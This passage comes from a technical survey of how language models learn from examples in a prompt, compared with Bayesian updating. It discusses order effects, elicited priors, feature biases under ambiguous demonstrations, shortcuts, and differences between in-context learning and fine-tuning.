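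Order effects seem to come from positional encoding, which gives a transformer each token's position. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin flips with and without it. The order of the flips slightly changed the predictions with any of four common types of encoding, but had no effect without encoding. Ordinary language models can't simply drop the encoding, because word order carries meaning. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) instead encourages generation that does not depend on order and filters out non-Bayesian output.

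The results of Falck and Chlon are compatible, because an error that barely affects a single prediction can grow when the model's output becomes its input. Suppose a model sees 100 flips, half of them ones, and always predicts the share of ones so far plus 0.02. Its first prediction, 0.52, adds only about 0.001 bits of expected loss. But if it generates 1,000 more flips and counts them as data, its average prediction rises to about 0.57.

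Falck and colleagues refute the claim that large language models do exact Bayesian updating. Their results don't rule out a useful approximation when a model makes one prediction from data that a user supplies. Chlon and colleagues provide good evidence of such an approximation on simple tasks with many examples, and weaker evidence when there are only a few.

Even a small extra log loss can matter when two goals are about equally probable. If the Bayesian probability of each is 0.5, and the model gives one of them 0.45 with the examples in one order and 0.55 in the other, the extra loss is only 0.007 bits. But a model that acts on the goal to which it assigns the higher probability will pursue a different goal depending on the order of the examples.

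### Conversations, trials and explicit reasoning

Later tests are closer to ordinary use. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers that the model had given independently largely prevented the drift. On coin flips, by contrast, drift was smallest in short continuations, possibly because those prompts already contained at least 20 observations. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

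*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters by revealing coin flips one at a time in a conversation. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but small models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. The prompt asked the models to predict the next flip, so some of the overshooting could come from models naming the likelier side rather than matching its frequency.

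In another task, the models had to use a series of film ratings to infer which of four types a user belonged to, and then predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at recognising the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Mittal and colleagues had found a similar gap in small networks between inferring a task and acting on it.

Order effects also appear when models judge evidence described in words. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested models on evidence from simulated court cases. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of a conviction fell sharply, although a Bayesian would reach the same conclusion in either order.

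Models that reason before they answer do much better. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how well models could identify invented proteins from experimental results. Each problem had new names and randomly chosen probabilities, so the models could not rely on remembered facts. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact posteriors and remained consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

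This is strong evidence that current models can apply Bayes' rule when a problem supplies the prior and the likelihoods, but a user who pastes in four emails supplies neither. Explicit reasoning may remove errors from the update, but the model still has to assign each rule a prior probability.

### A chain that converges to the prior

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried to measure such priors with iterated learning, a method from psychology. One learner sees some data and chooses a hypothesis, which is used to generate data for the next learner, and so on. If every learner has the same prior and chooses each hypothesis with its posterior probability, each hypothesis eventually appears in the chain with a frequency equal to its prior probability.

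To see why, suppose the hypotheses in one round already follow the prior p(h). The data d that they generate then have the overall probability p(d), and the next learner's hypotheses h′ have the probability

Σ_d p(h′ | d) p(d) = p(h′)

Once the chain reaches the prior distribution, it therefore stays there. A chain that starts elsewhere approaches the prior because each round passes on only a limited amount of data, so information about the starting point is gradually lost. Statisticians use the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions.

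The email example shows how quickly a chain of learners can converge to the prior. The prior for the anger rule is still 0.8, and the error rate is still 5%. In each round, the learner sees one labelled calm refund request, samples a rule from its posterior, and uses that rule to label another such request for the next learner. If every chain starts with the refund rule, about 79% of the chains hold that rule after one round, 37% after five and 22% after twelve. If every chain starts with the anger rule, about 20% hold the refund rule after twelve rounds. Both twelve-round figures are close to the refund rule's prior of 0.2.

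Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4 for each question, using a fresh prompt in each round. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1 so that GPT-4 sampled from its own probabilities. In one set of chains, GPT-4 received a man's current age and predicted the age he would live to. The age in the next round was a random number between 1 and that prediction. In another set, GPT-4 received the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. That prediction set the coin's bias for the ten flips in the next round.

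The recovered distributions often resembled those from experiments with people. The most common values were similar for lifespans, film lengths, baking times and other everyday quantities. People overestimate how long Egyptian pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4's answers were more realistic. The distribution for coins was U-shaped, with most of the weight near all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths also applied the method to future events and obtained median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

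One experiment tested whether a recovered prior could predict GPT-4's other answers. GPT-4 estimated how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, including for some sample sizes that had not appeared in the chains. For proteins that switch the gene on, the predictions of a Bayesian model correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86 with the recovered prior and 0.85 with a uniform prior. For proteins that switch it off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error. The recovered priors therefore contained some information, but not much more than a uniform prior in these tests.

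### When the answers are not samples

The method assumes that a model samples its answers from a posterior. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, object that models often answer almost deterministically, even at a temperature of 1. Suppose a model that sees seven heads in ten flips always predicts 70 heads in 100. The next ten flips then come from a coin with a 70% chance of heads. Chance moves the proportion up and down from round to round until all ten flips land the same way. The model then predicts 0 or 100 heads, and the chain can never leave that state.

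Deterministic answers can produce a U-shaped distribution even if the model doesn't believe that coins are strongly biased towards heads or tails. The probability that a chain ends at all heads equals its starting proportion of heads. The GPT-4 chains started from proportions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so deterministic answers could have produced the U-shape that Zhu and Griffiths interpreted as a prior.

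Cui and Yu ran the coin chains with six models from different starting points to check whether the results were priors. Chains of posterior samples eventually stop depending on where they started, so a result that still depends on the starting point cannot be a prior.

| Model | Does the start affect the result? | Where the coin chains end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | All heads or all tails, in proportions set by the start |
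| GPT-4o | No | Nearly always at all heads |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | Away from all heads |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | No | Spread around half heads |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | Mostly at low proportions of heads |

GPT-4o passed the check, but its result probably wasn't a prior either. It avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at all heads. When predicting lifespans, all six models produced similar distributions from every starting point. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4 itself, so their explanation of its U-shaped result is plausible but unconfirmed.

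Even when a chain's results no longer depend on its starting point, they can also differ from the model's prior. Suppose a model has a uniform prior over the coin's bias but always reports the posterior mean, which after ten flips is (heads + 1)/12. Its answers will settle into a distribution that peaks around 0.5 and has a standard deviation of about 0.22, whereas the uniform prior has no peak and a standard deviation of 0.29. The Claude models' results could therefore reflect a prior that most coins are nearly fair, or a broader prior combined with a tendency to report the posterior mean.

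### The prior a model states and the one it uses

A more direct method is to have the language model state its prior. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) did this for medical prediction. A language model estimated how much weight each patient feature should have in a linear formula, and how uncertain that estimate was. Capstick and colleagues repeated the question with 100 differently worded task descriptions and combined the answers into a prior for an ordinary statistical model. On a private dataset about urinary tract infections in people with dementia, the statistical model reached good accuracy more than six months earlier in the study with this prior than with an uninformative one.

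They then checked whether GPT-3.5-turbo used its stated prior when it made predictions itself. They told it to predict with a linear formula, gave it randomly chosen patient features but no labelled examples, and found the coefficients that best fitted its answers. They repeated this many times and compared the resulting distribution of coefficients with the stated prior on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The difference was 0.15 for thyroid disease, 0.18 for heart disease, 0.31 for breast cancer, 0.38 for diabetes and 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The coefficients the model used were often close to zero, so it seems to have made little use of medical knowledge that it could state when asked.

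Capstick and colleagues also tested the model's updates by giving it 25 labelled examples and comparing its new coefficients with those that Bayes' rule would produce from its earlier ones. The two agreed well for diabetes but not for heart disease. On the breast cancer and thyroid data, the model no longer followed a linear formula closely enough for a reliable comparison.

A prior from iterated learning can still be valid if the model fails the martingale test. The GPT-4 chains used a fresh prompt in each round, and the coin prompts gave only the total numbers of heads and tails, so neither the order of the flips nor a long self-generated sequence could distort the answers. The errors in uncertainty are a bigger problem, because the chain reaches the prior only if the spread of the answers matches the posterior. GPT-3.5 was overconfident when given little data, and each round of a chain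 provides little.

The method also depends on the researchers' assumptions about how the data arise. The lifespan chains recover GPT-4's prior only if GPT-4 assumes, as the researchers did, that the man was equally likely to be any age up to the age at which he died. If GPT-4 assumes that people who ask about life expectancy are usually old, the chains will converge to something other than its prior.

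A model that doesn't update exactly as a Bayesian would may not have a single prior that applies to every prompt. A distribution is still useful for similar prompts if it is the same from every starting point and predicts the model's answers to separate questions. The lifespan results meet the first condition for six models, and GPT-4's causal judgements modestly support the second. A U-shaped distribution for coins from a single set of starting points meets neither condition. The AutoElicit results give reason for particular caution about goals, because a model may correctly state which goal most users would have and still give that goal little weight when it continues their examples.

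## Text labels that fit two rules at once

A more direct way to find out what a model prefers is to give it examples that fit two rules, then a case where the rules disagree. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did this with ordinary text in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In their main illustration, positive film reviews are labeled 1 and negative restaurant reviews are labeled 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. A positive restaurant review separates the two rules because it gets a 1 under the sentiment rule and a 0 under the topic rule.

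### Sixteen examples and 1,200 tests

Each prompt held 16 demonstrations in random order, eight with each label, and both rules fitted all of them. The labels were plain digits, which gave no hint of the task. On the 1,200 test items, the two rules always disagreed. For a rule h and a model whose answer to item x is f(x), Si and colleagues defined

h-accuracy = share of test items for which f(x) = h(x)

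Every answer agrees with exactly one of the two rules, so the rules' h-accuracies add up to 100%. If a model scores 90% for sentiment and 10% for topic, it has what Si and colleagues call a feature bias towards sentiment. A score of 50% is harder to interpret, because the model might have no preference, or it might be guessing or giving every item the same label.

They tested two versions of GPT-3 in January 2023, so the results are now historical. The versions were davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which had also gone through instruction tuning. For each dataset, they compared the standard rule, which the original labels follow, with several alternatives. The table gives the average h-accuracy of the standard rule.

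| Dataset | Standard rule | Some alternatives | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and restaurant reviews | Sentiment | Topic, length, final punctuation | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Toxicity | Gender, race or religion mentioned | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Whether the first implies the second | Genre, shared words, negation | 31.9% | 66.1% |
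| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | Whether the answer is yes | Question word, passage length | 38.2% | 73.4% |

Both models had a strong bias toward sentiment over most alternatives. When the alternative was topic, however, davinci's split was nearly even, at 56.1% for sentiment, compared with 92.4% for text-davinci-002.

On the inference and question-answering datasets, the base model, davinci, leaned towards the alternatives, while the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 leaned towards the standard task. Davinci's strongest preference on MultiNLI was for genre, such as government documents versus fiction, although Si and colleagues describe the alternatives as shallow features. It followed genre on 88.5% of test items, but split almost evenly between the standard task and sentence length when length was the alternative. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed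 text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. The two models also had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

Neither model had a clear overall preference on the toxicity data. Si and colleagues warn against concluding from this one setting that the models have no biases about gender, race or religion.

### Four ways to change the preference

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards a chosen rule, using one change to the prompt at a time:

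- Label words replaced the digits with meaningful words, such as "positive" and "negative" for sentiment.
- An instruction at the start of the prompt described the rule.
- An explanation after each example gave the reason for its label, for instance that the review ended with an exclamation mark.
- Separating examples replaced eight of the 16 demonstrations with ones that fitted only the chosen rule.

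The first row of the next table gives the h-accuracy of the chosen rule without any change, and the other rows give the average gain or loss in percentage points. The columns for the standard rule leave out the review data, where both models already preferred sentiment.

| Change to the prompt | davinci, towards the standard rule | text-davinci-002, towards the standard rule | davinci, towards the alternative | text-davinci-002, towards the alternative |
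|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Separating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions hardly helped the base model. When told to label by topic, davinci followed topic less often than before (22.4% of items, down from 43.9%). For text-davinci-002, instructions worked slightly better on average than separating examples, but the model's h-accuracies, given below, differed greatly between rules.

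| Chosen rule and its rival | No change | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Separating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, not sentiment | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Final punctuation, not sentiment | 0.9% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% | 2.0% |
| Negation, not implication | 34.7% | 33.8% | 63.4% | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Question word, not answer | 20.3% | 99.9% | 16.5% | 60.6% | 31.1% |

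Each of the four changes made the model follow topic on most items. For the question word, only the label words worked almost perfectly, probably because "be" and "do" nearly repeat the words the model had to detect. Explanations appear to have worked best for steering the model towards punctuation, but a model that gave every review the same label would also have scored about 50%.

### Why an instruction can outweigh examples

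The odds form of Bayes' rule can account for part of this pattern. If the labels and the instruction are independent once the user's goal is fixed, then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the labels × likelihood ratio of the instruction

Suppose a model starts with odds of 500 to 1 for sentiment over punctuation. Examples that fit both rules leave these odds unchanged. The effect of eight examples that fit only the punctuation rule depends on the probability the model assigns to a label being wrong. If that probability is 5%, each example favours punctuation by 19 to 1, and the eight together far outweigh the starting odds. If it is 40%, each example favours punctuation by 1.5 to 1, and the eight together by about 26 to 1, which is too little to reverse the starting odds.

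An instruction can be much stronger evidence than a labelled example. Many people mislabel examples, but hardly anyone who wants sentiment labels asks for labels based on exclamation marks. Suppose a user who wants punctuation labels is 10,000 times as likely to make that request as one who wants sentiment labels.

| Evidence in the prompt | Odds, sentiment to punctuation | Probability of sentiment |
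|---|---|---|
| 16 examples that fit both rules | 500 : 1 | 0.998 |
| Eight that fit both and eight that separate them, 40% errors expected | 500 : 26 | 0.95 |
| 16 that fit both and an instruction to use punctuation | 500 : 10,000 | 0.05 |

The negation results resemble this example. Eight separating examples barely changed text-davinci-002's h-accuracy for negation, while an instruction raised it by 29 points. A model has to learn both these likelihoods and its prior in training. A base model may have seen little text in which an instruction reliably predicts the labels below it, which would explain why davinci gained so little.

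But a strong prior doesn't fully explain the difference between topic and punctuation. If the model expects the same error rate for both rules, eight separating examples give the same likelihood ratio for each. Yet they raised h-accuracy from 7.6% to 99.3% for topic and only from 0.9% to 2.0% for punctuation. The model's prior for punctuation might have been extremely low, since h-accuracy records only which label the model ranked first and not by how much. But an instruction that names the punctuation marks should have overcome even a very low prior, and it raised h-accuracy only to about 15%.

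A more likely explanation is that the model had trouble using punctuation at all. Si and colleagues similarly suggest that the number of words two sentences share is harder for models to recognise. A test in which only punctuation predicted the labels would help to show whether the model could not use punctuation or just favoured the other rule. In Shah and colleagues' terms, text-davinci-002 had a goal failure if the user meant the labels to mark topic, because a short instruction corrected it. If the user meant them to mark punctuation, the failure looks more like one of capability.

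### Shortcuts in later models

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in the examples but is not what the user meant. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) showed that models pick up shortcuts planted in a prompt. *In-Context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* found that the conventional way of training transformers specifically to learn from examples also leaves them susceptible to shortcuts.

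Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested text length as a shortcut in five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models the eight longest examples of one class and the eight shortest of the other. Accuracy then fell on test items whose length didn't match the examples of their class. The bias generally appeared at around eight examples and usually grew with more. In one test of Llama 3 8B, an average difference of about three words between the classes was enough to produce it. In one model family, with sizes up to 6.7 billion parameters, the bias did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

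This growth seems to conflict with the email example, where forty more ambiguous emails would not change the odds. The difference may be that the small models could not reliably recognise the intended feature. Suppose a model is poor at judging whether one sentence implies another, so it gives each correct label a probability of only 0.6 under the implication rule but 0.95 under the length rule. Each example then favours the length rule by about 1.6 to 1, and eight examples together favour it by about 40 to 1. Examples that fit both rules equally well for a person can therefore favour one rule for a model. The same effect could have contributed to davinci's preferences on MultiNLI and BoolQ.

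Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, ran an experiment much like Si and colleagues' on Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Claude. A model might be told that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", then asked to name a yellow cube. The models generally relied on shape more than colour, as people do, and the preference was usually stronger with photographs than with descriptions.

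In descriptions, the models gave more weight to whichever feature came first. "An object that has color red and shape cube" led to more generalisation by colour than the same description with the features reversed. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may draw on a convention of human language, since speakers tend to mention what matters. If so, a user's wording acts as evidence about the goal, whether or not the user intended it. The size and even the direction of these effects varied between models and tasks, so the results don't support a general rule about current models' biases.

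Reasoning models also find rules that their users did not intend. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a transformation. The models had to transform a new grid and state the rule they used. When the grids were written as numbers, o3 at medium effort got 77.1% of the answers right, compared with 73.0% for people. But the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

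In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The puzzle's designers treated the colour numbers as arbitrary, but a model that received only numbers could use them as easily as any other feature. In another puzzle, Claude and Gemini reached the right answer with an unintended rule, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

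Newer open-weight models still have trouble with such puzzles. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) used 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63.5% across the test grids, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of these failures are probably mistakes in applying the right rule. A model that knew every rule but got 5% of grids wrong would get all ten right on only about 60% of puzzles. Stronger closed models, which the study didn't test, may do better.

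### Where the preferences come from

Si and colleagues could not say how pretraining produces feature biases. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, offer a partial answer. They gave five small base models lists of four words from one category, such as birds, and measured how the list changed the model's internal representation of its last word. They then tried to predict this change with a simple formula:

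representation of the shared concept ≈ A × average of the four words' embeddings

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word before the model uses any context. The matrix A strengthens some features and weakens others, and it is the same for every prompt. On new lists, the formula achieved more than 80% of the best possible score at most layers. A neural network that could adjust the weighting to each list did no better.

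This suggests that a model learns during training which features usually matter and reuses that weighting in every prompt. Whether a word names a bird, for example, is usually more relevant than whether its second letter is a vowel. Such a weighting would favour sentiment and topic over punctuation before the model had seen any labels. The evidence comes from familiar categories and models with at most 7 billion parameters. The order of the words also had a large effect, which the formula can't capture.

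Examples can also activate two tasks at once. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied prompts that match products with their producers. Some pairs were ambiguous, such as "Hwasong-6: North Korea", where the answer could be a producer or a country. These pairs weakened the internal signals for the producer task and activated those for the country task.

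### Two users with the same examples

Si and colleagues point out that a user could have intended either rule. Suppose 70% of the people who write the film-and-restaurant prompt want sentiment labels and 30% want topic labels. A model that always labels by sentiment would satisfy 70% of them. No model can do better from the examples alone, so even the best bias fails 30% of these users. A model that chose sentiment 70% of the time and topic 30% of the time would satisfy only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

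Having no bias would not help either. The base model was close to even between sentiment and topic, so whichever one a user wanted, it would have mislabeled about half of the reviews where the two rules give different labels. The bias of text-davinci-002 made it very useful to users who wanted sentiment and worse than chance for users who wanted topic.

The second group might not notice. If sentiment and topic disagree on only a tenth of a user's reviews, and the model makes no other mistakes, a user who wants topic will still find about 91% of the labels correct. The errors would all be on positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, and a quick check could easily miss them.

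The choice of examples can also create an unintended difference between groups of people. Guo, Gao and colleagues, in *The Silent Amplifier*, had models identify emotions in sentences about men and women. In an extreme case, when the prompt contained examples, OPT-6.7B recognised sadness in 88% of the sentences about women and 42% of those about men. Without examples, the figures were 52% and 68%.

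A two-sentence instruction made text-davinci-002 follow the topic rule on 98.9% of test items. A model could also ask the user which rule they meant. But a user has to notice an ambiguity to write such an instruction, and even examples made for research can be ambiguous. Mondorf and colleagues checked their generated puzzles by hand and found that 6.2% had examples that were ambiguous or followed no consistent rule.

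## The same information given in the prompt or by fine-tuning

A shop owner with a few sorted emails can paste them into a prompt or use them to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples so that its weights change. If both methods amounted to the same Bayesian update, the model should treat a new email the same way in either case. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts both ways. In most of their tests, the model generalized better from the facts when they were in its prompt.

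### Facts read forwards and backwards

The clearest difference came from a set of 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the test, the model was given the description of one of those celebrities and had to choose the matching name from four options. With the whole dataset in the prompt, accuracy was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, it was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model always chose names that had come after a description in training.

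Bayes' rule shows what the fine-tuned model was missing:

p(name | description) ∝ p(description | name) p(name)

Suppose the four names are equally likely before training, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the description after "Daphne Barrington" from 0.001 to 0.5 while leaving it at 0.001 for the others. A learner with consistent beliefs would then give her name a probability of 0.5/0.503, or about 99%, when it saw the description. But fine-tuning lowers the loss only on the text in the order it appears, which doesn't require the model to predict the name correctly from the description.

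Lampinen and colleagues also built datasets from nonsense words, so the model could not rely on what it already knew. One had 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten examples. Another had 69 pairs of premises, each implying a conclusion. The largest kept the structure of real-world knowledge and had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects.

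| Test | Facts in the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, from description to name | Near ceiling | Near zero |
| Reversed nonsense comparisons | Somewhat better | Worse than the prompt |
| Conclusions from two premises | Much better | Above chance |
| Reversals within the articles | Better | Above chance |
| Categories with only one stated fact | Barely better | Poor |

The articles qualify the first result, because fine-tuning alone gave the model some ability to reverse a fact that belonged to a larger body of knowledge. If the training text also mentions that eagles have wings, for example, the model has another way to connect eagles with birds.

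The advantage of the prompt also depends on the model. On some tests, including the one on premises, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Even the larger model had trouble with long prompts, so the researchers gave it only an eighth of the documents from the largest datasets, which repeated many of the facts. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, its accuracy in context fell substantially.

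### Training on inferences made in context

Lampinen and colleagues used in-context learning, the stronger method, to improve fine-tuning. They prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also put the whole dataset in its prompt and asked it what each document implied in combination with the others. They added the outputs to the fine-tuning data.

Training on the inferences raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy to about the level achieved with the prompt on the celebrity test, and above it on many of the article tests. The inferences added no new facts about the invented world, but they stated what the original text only implied, so the training loss now covered it. The single-fact categories remained difficult.

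*Latent learning* (2025) suggests more broadly that what a model learns in its weights stays closer to the task or format of the original experience, while retrieving the experience itself lets the model use it more flexibly. Fine-tuning still has practical advantages. When Lampinen and colleagues tested models on an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, putting examples in the prompt worked better when there were few, but only fine-tuning kept improving as they added more.

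### Following a rule or the most similar examples

An earlier paper by Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, found a different contrast between weights and prompts. In a version of its test that fits the shop owner's problem, the examples are a calm and an angry email about delivery times, both unflagged, and a flagged angry refund request. The new email is a calm refund request.

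Suppose a new email asks for a refund, as the flagged example does, but resembles an unflagged example in tone. A model that generalizes by rule uses the simplest feature that separates the labels, here whether the email asks for a refund, and flags the new email. A model that generalizes by similarity to stored examples, or exemplars, flags it half the time because it resembles both examples.

Small transformers trained on artificial stimuli followed the rule when they had learned the examples in their weights, but split evenly between the two labels when they received the examples in context. However, when Chan and colleagues trained a network on sequences that required a rule, it followed rules in context too.

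Chan and colleagues then gave pretrained language models the names of coloured shapes, each paired with a nonsense label. A model with 1 billion parameters generalized almost purely by similarity, while one with 70 billion relied partly on rules. The researchers suggest that language contains many simple rules and that larger models are better at picking them up.

However, a model's size does not reliably predict whether it will copy an example or apply a definition. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts that defined word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The examples covered three of the four combinations, and the question asked for the fourth, "big" and "many". The correct answer was "wug-or-nak", but a model that copied the closest example would answer "wug-or-um". Six models clearly favoured the copied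 answer, eight favoured the correct one, and three fell in between. Pythia-12B copied, whereas the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

This preference can change during pretraining. In OLMo-2-7B, the requested meaning began to influence the answer more than the closest example did between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, but accuracy did not pass chance until about 1.5 trillion. Another model learned to form the missing word after further training on documents that defined endings and then asked about them, but not after training on documents that only contained definitions. The bias of in-context learning is therefore partly learned through weight updates.

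Chan's networks look more flexible when they learn in weights, while Lampinen's model looks more flexible when it learns in context, but the two were tested on different tasks. Chan's networks had to choose which feature determines a label, whereas Lampinen's model had to reverse facts or combine them. Lampinen's model had also had a lot of practice using text in its prompt.

### The same accuracy by different routes

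In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) treated the two methods as learning algorithms and gave both the same examples in the same order. Each example was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 with the label "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line divided the two classes, and its angle varied from task to task. Given up to 200 examples per class, Llama3-8B reached similar accuracy by both methods.

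In-context learning and fine-tuning produced different errors. In context, the model tended to extend a label to other pairs that shared a number with an example. It also tended to label pairs by which of the two numbers was larger, which corresponds to a line at 45 degrees. Its answers implied a line that was too steep when the true angle was 30 degrees and too shallow when it was 60 degrees. Fine-tuning also worked best at the easy angles but was less biased towards 45 degrees. Confavreux and colleagues conclude that in-context learning keeps stronger priors from pretraining than fine-tuning does.

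Changing the order of the examples produced a more striking error. When "Baz" and "Rud" strictly alternated, the model in context gave every new pair the next label in the alternation, regardless of its numbers. These examples were underspecified, since the alternation and the dividing line both fitted every label. The alternation was also strong evidence for a rule about order. With ten examples of each class, a random order would strictly alternate starting with Baz only once in 184,756 times. A fine-tuned model answers without the other examples in its prompt, so it cannot continue such a pattern. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect in context.

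Confavreux and colleagues also compared the models' activations. By the middle layers, fine-tuning had pushed them into two clusters, one for each label, and removed much of the other information about the numbers. When the examples were in the prompt, the activations still reflected the individual inputs. That loss of information could explain why fine-tuned knowledge is less flexible, because a model that retains little besides the label has little information for answering a different question. The evidence is only correlational, and fine-tuning only a small set of added weights produced less clustering.

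Prompting does not always generalize better than fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on artificial grammars with 18 open models. Fine-tuning was generally better at telling new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. The methods did equally well on strings from a different grammar, and both succeeded only when that grammar was close to the one the model had learned. They ranked strings similarly when the model had partly learned the grammar, but less similarly as it learned the grammar better.

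Ghosh and colleagues attribute earlier disagreements to unequal comparisons, such as those with different numbers of examples, different model sizes or too little fine-tuning. The type of test also matters. They used grammars to test pattern recognition, where many training examples help, while Lampinen and colleagues mostly tested inference from stated facts.

### A Bayesian account of three methods

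Despite these differences, Fan (2026) proposes in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that in-context learning, supervised fine-tuning and a common form of reinforcement learning are the same kind of update. Each combines a starting model with new evidence to define a target distribution, and approximates that target as closely as the network allows.

For in-context learning, the target is the posterior predictive. For reinforcement learning, the evidence is a reward r(y), and a penalty β discourages the model from moving away from its starting probabilities π₀(y). The best answer probabilities are then

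π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward in place of the likelihood. Suppose a model flags a calm refund request with a probability of 0.2, flagging it earns a reward of 1, not flagging it earns 0, and β is 0.5. The odds in favour of flagging are multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the probability rises to 0.65. With β at 0.34, the reward would multiply the odds by about 19, as much as one separating example did in the original email calculation.

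The second step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers sampled from the target distribution. This minimises KL(target ‖ model), the same divergence that measured excess loss in the meta-learning argument.

The proposal assumes that a task's examples are exchangeable, that the network can represent the target, and that the starting model already gives some probability to every answer the target allows. Fan claims the equivalence only for the objectives and the form of the updates, and accepts that the methods get their learning signals in different ways.

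The measured differences fit only part of this account. The effect of alternating labels violates exchangeability, which Fan would treat as a departure from the ideal. The reversal result is a bigger problem for the account because ordinary fine-tuning uses the labels in the dataset rather than samples from a posterior predictive. With enough training on four emails, the model can give those four labels a probability near one, but the loss does not constrain its answers to any other email. The prior affects the result only through the starting weights and the path that training takes from them.

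Lampinen's remedy comes much closer to what Fan's derivation requires. It has a model draw conclusions from the data in context and then trains on those conclusions, so the fine-tuning targets resemble samples from an in-context posterior. Fine-tuning this way matched or outperformed putting the data in the prompt, which is good evidence for a connection between the methods. The result also suggests that fine-tuning on the original data alone is a different operation.

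Fan's own experiments don't compare ordinary demonstrations in a prompt with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, so they don't settle the question. In those experiments, two reinforcement learning algorithms produced almost identical updates to Qwen3-4B when the training samples overlapped well with the target. Even then, reward-weighted fine-tuning moved the weights in a quite different direction, with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 (identical directions would give 1).

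### Goals that training puts into the weights

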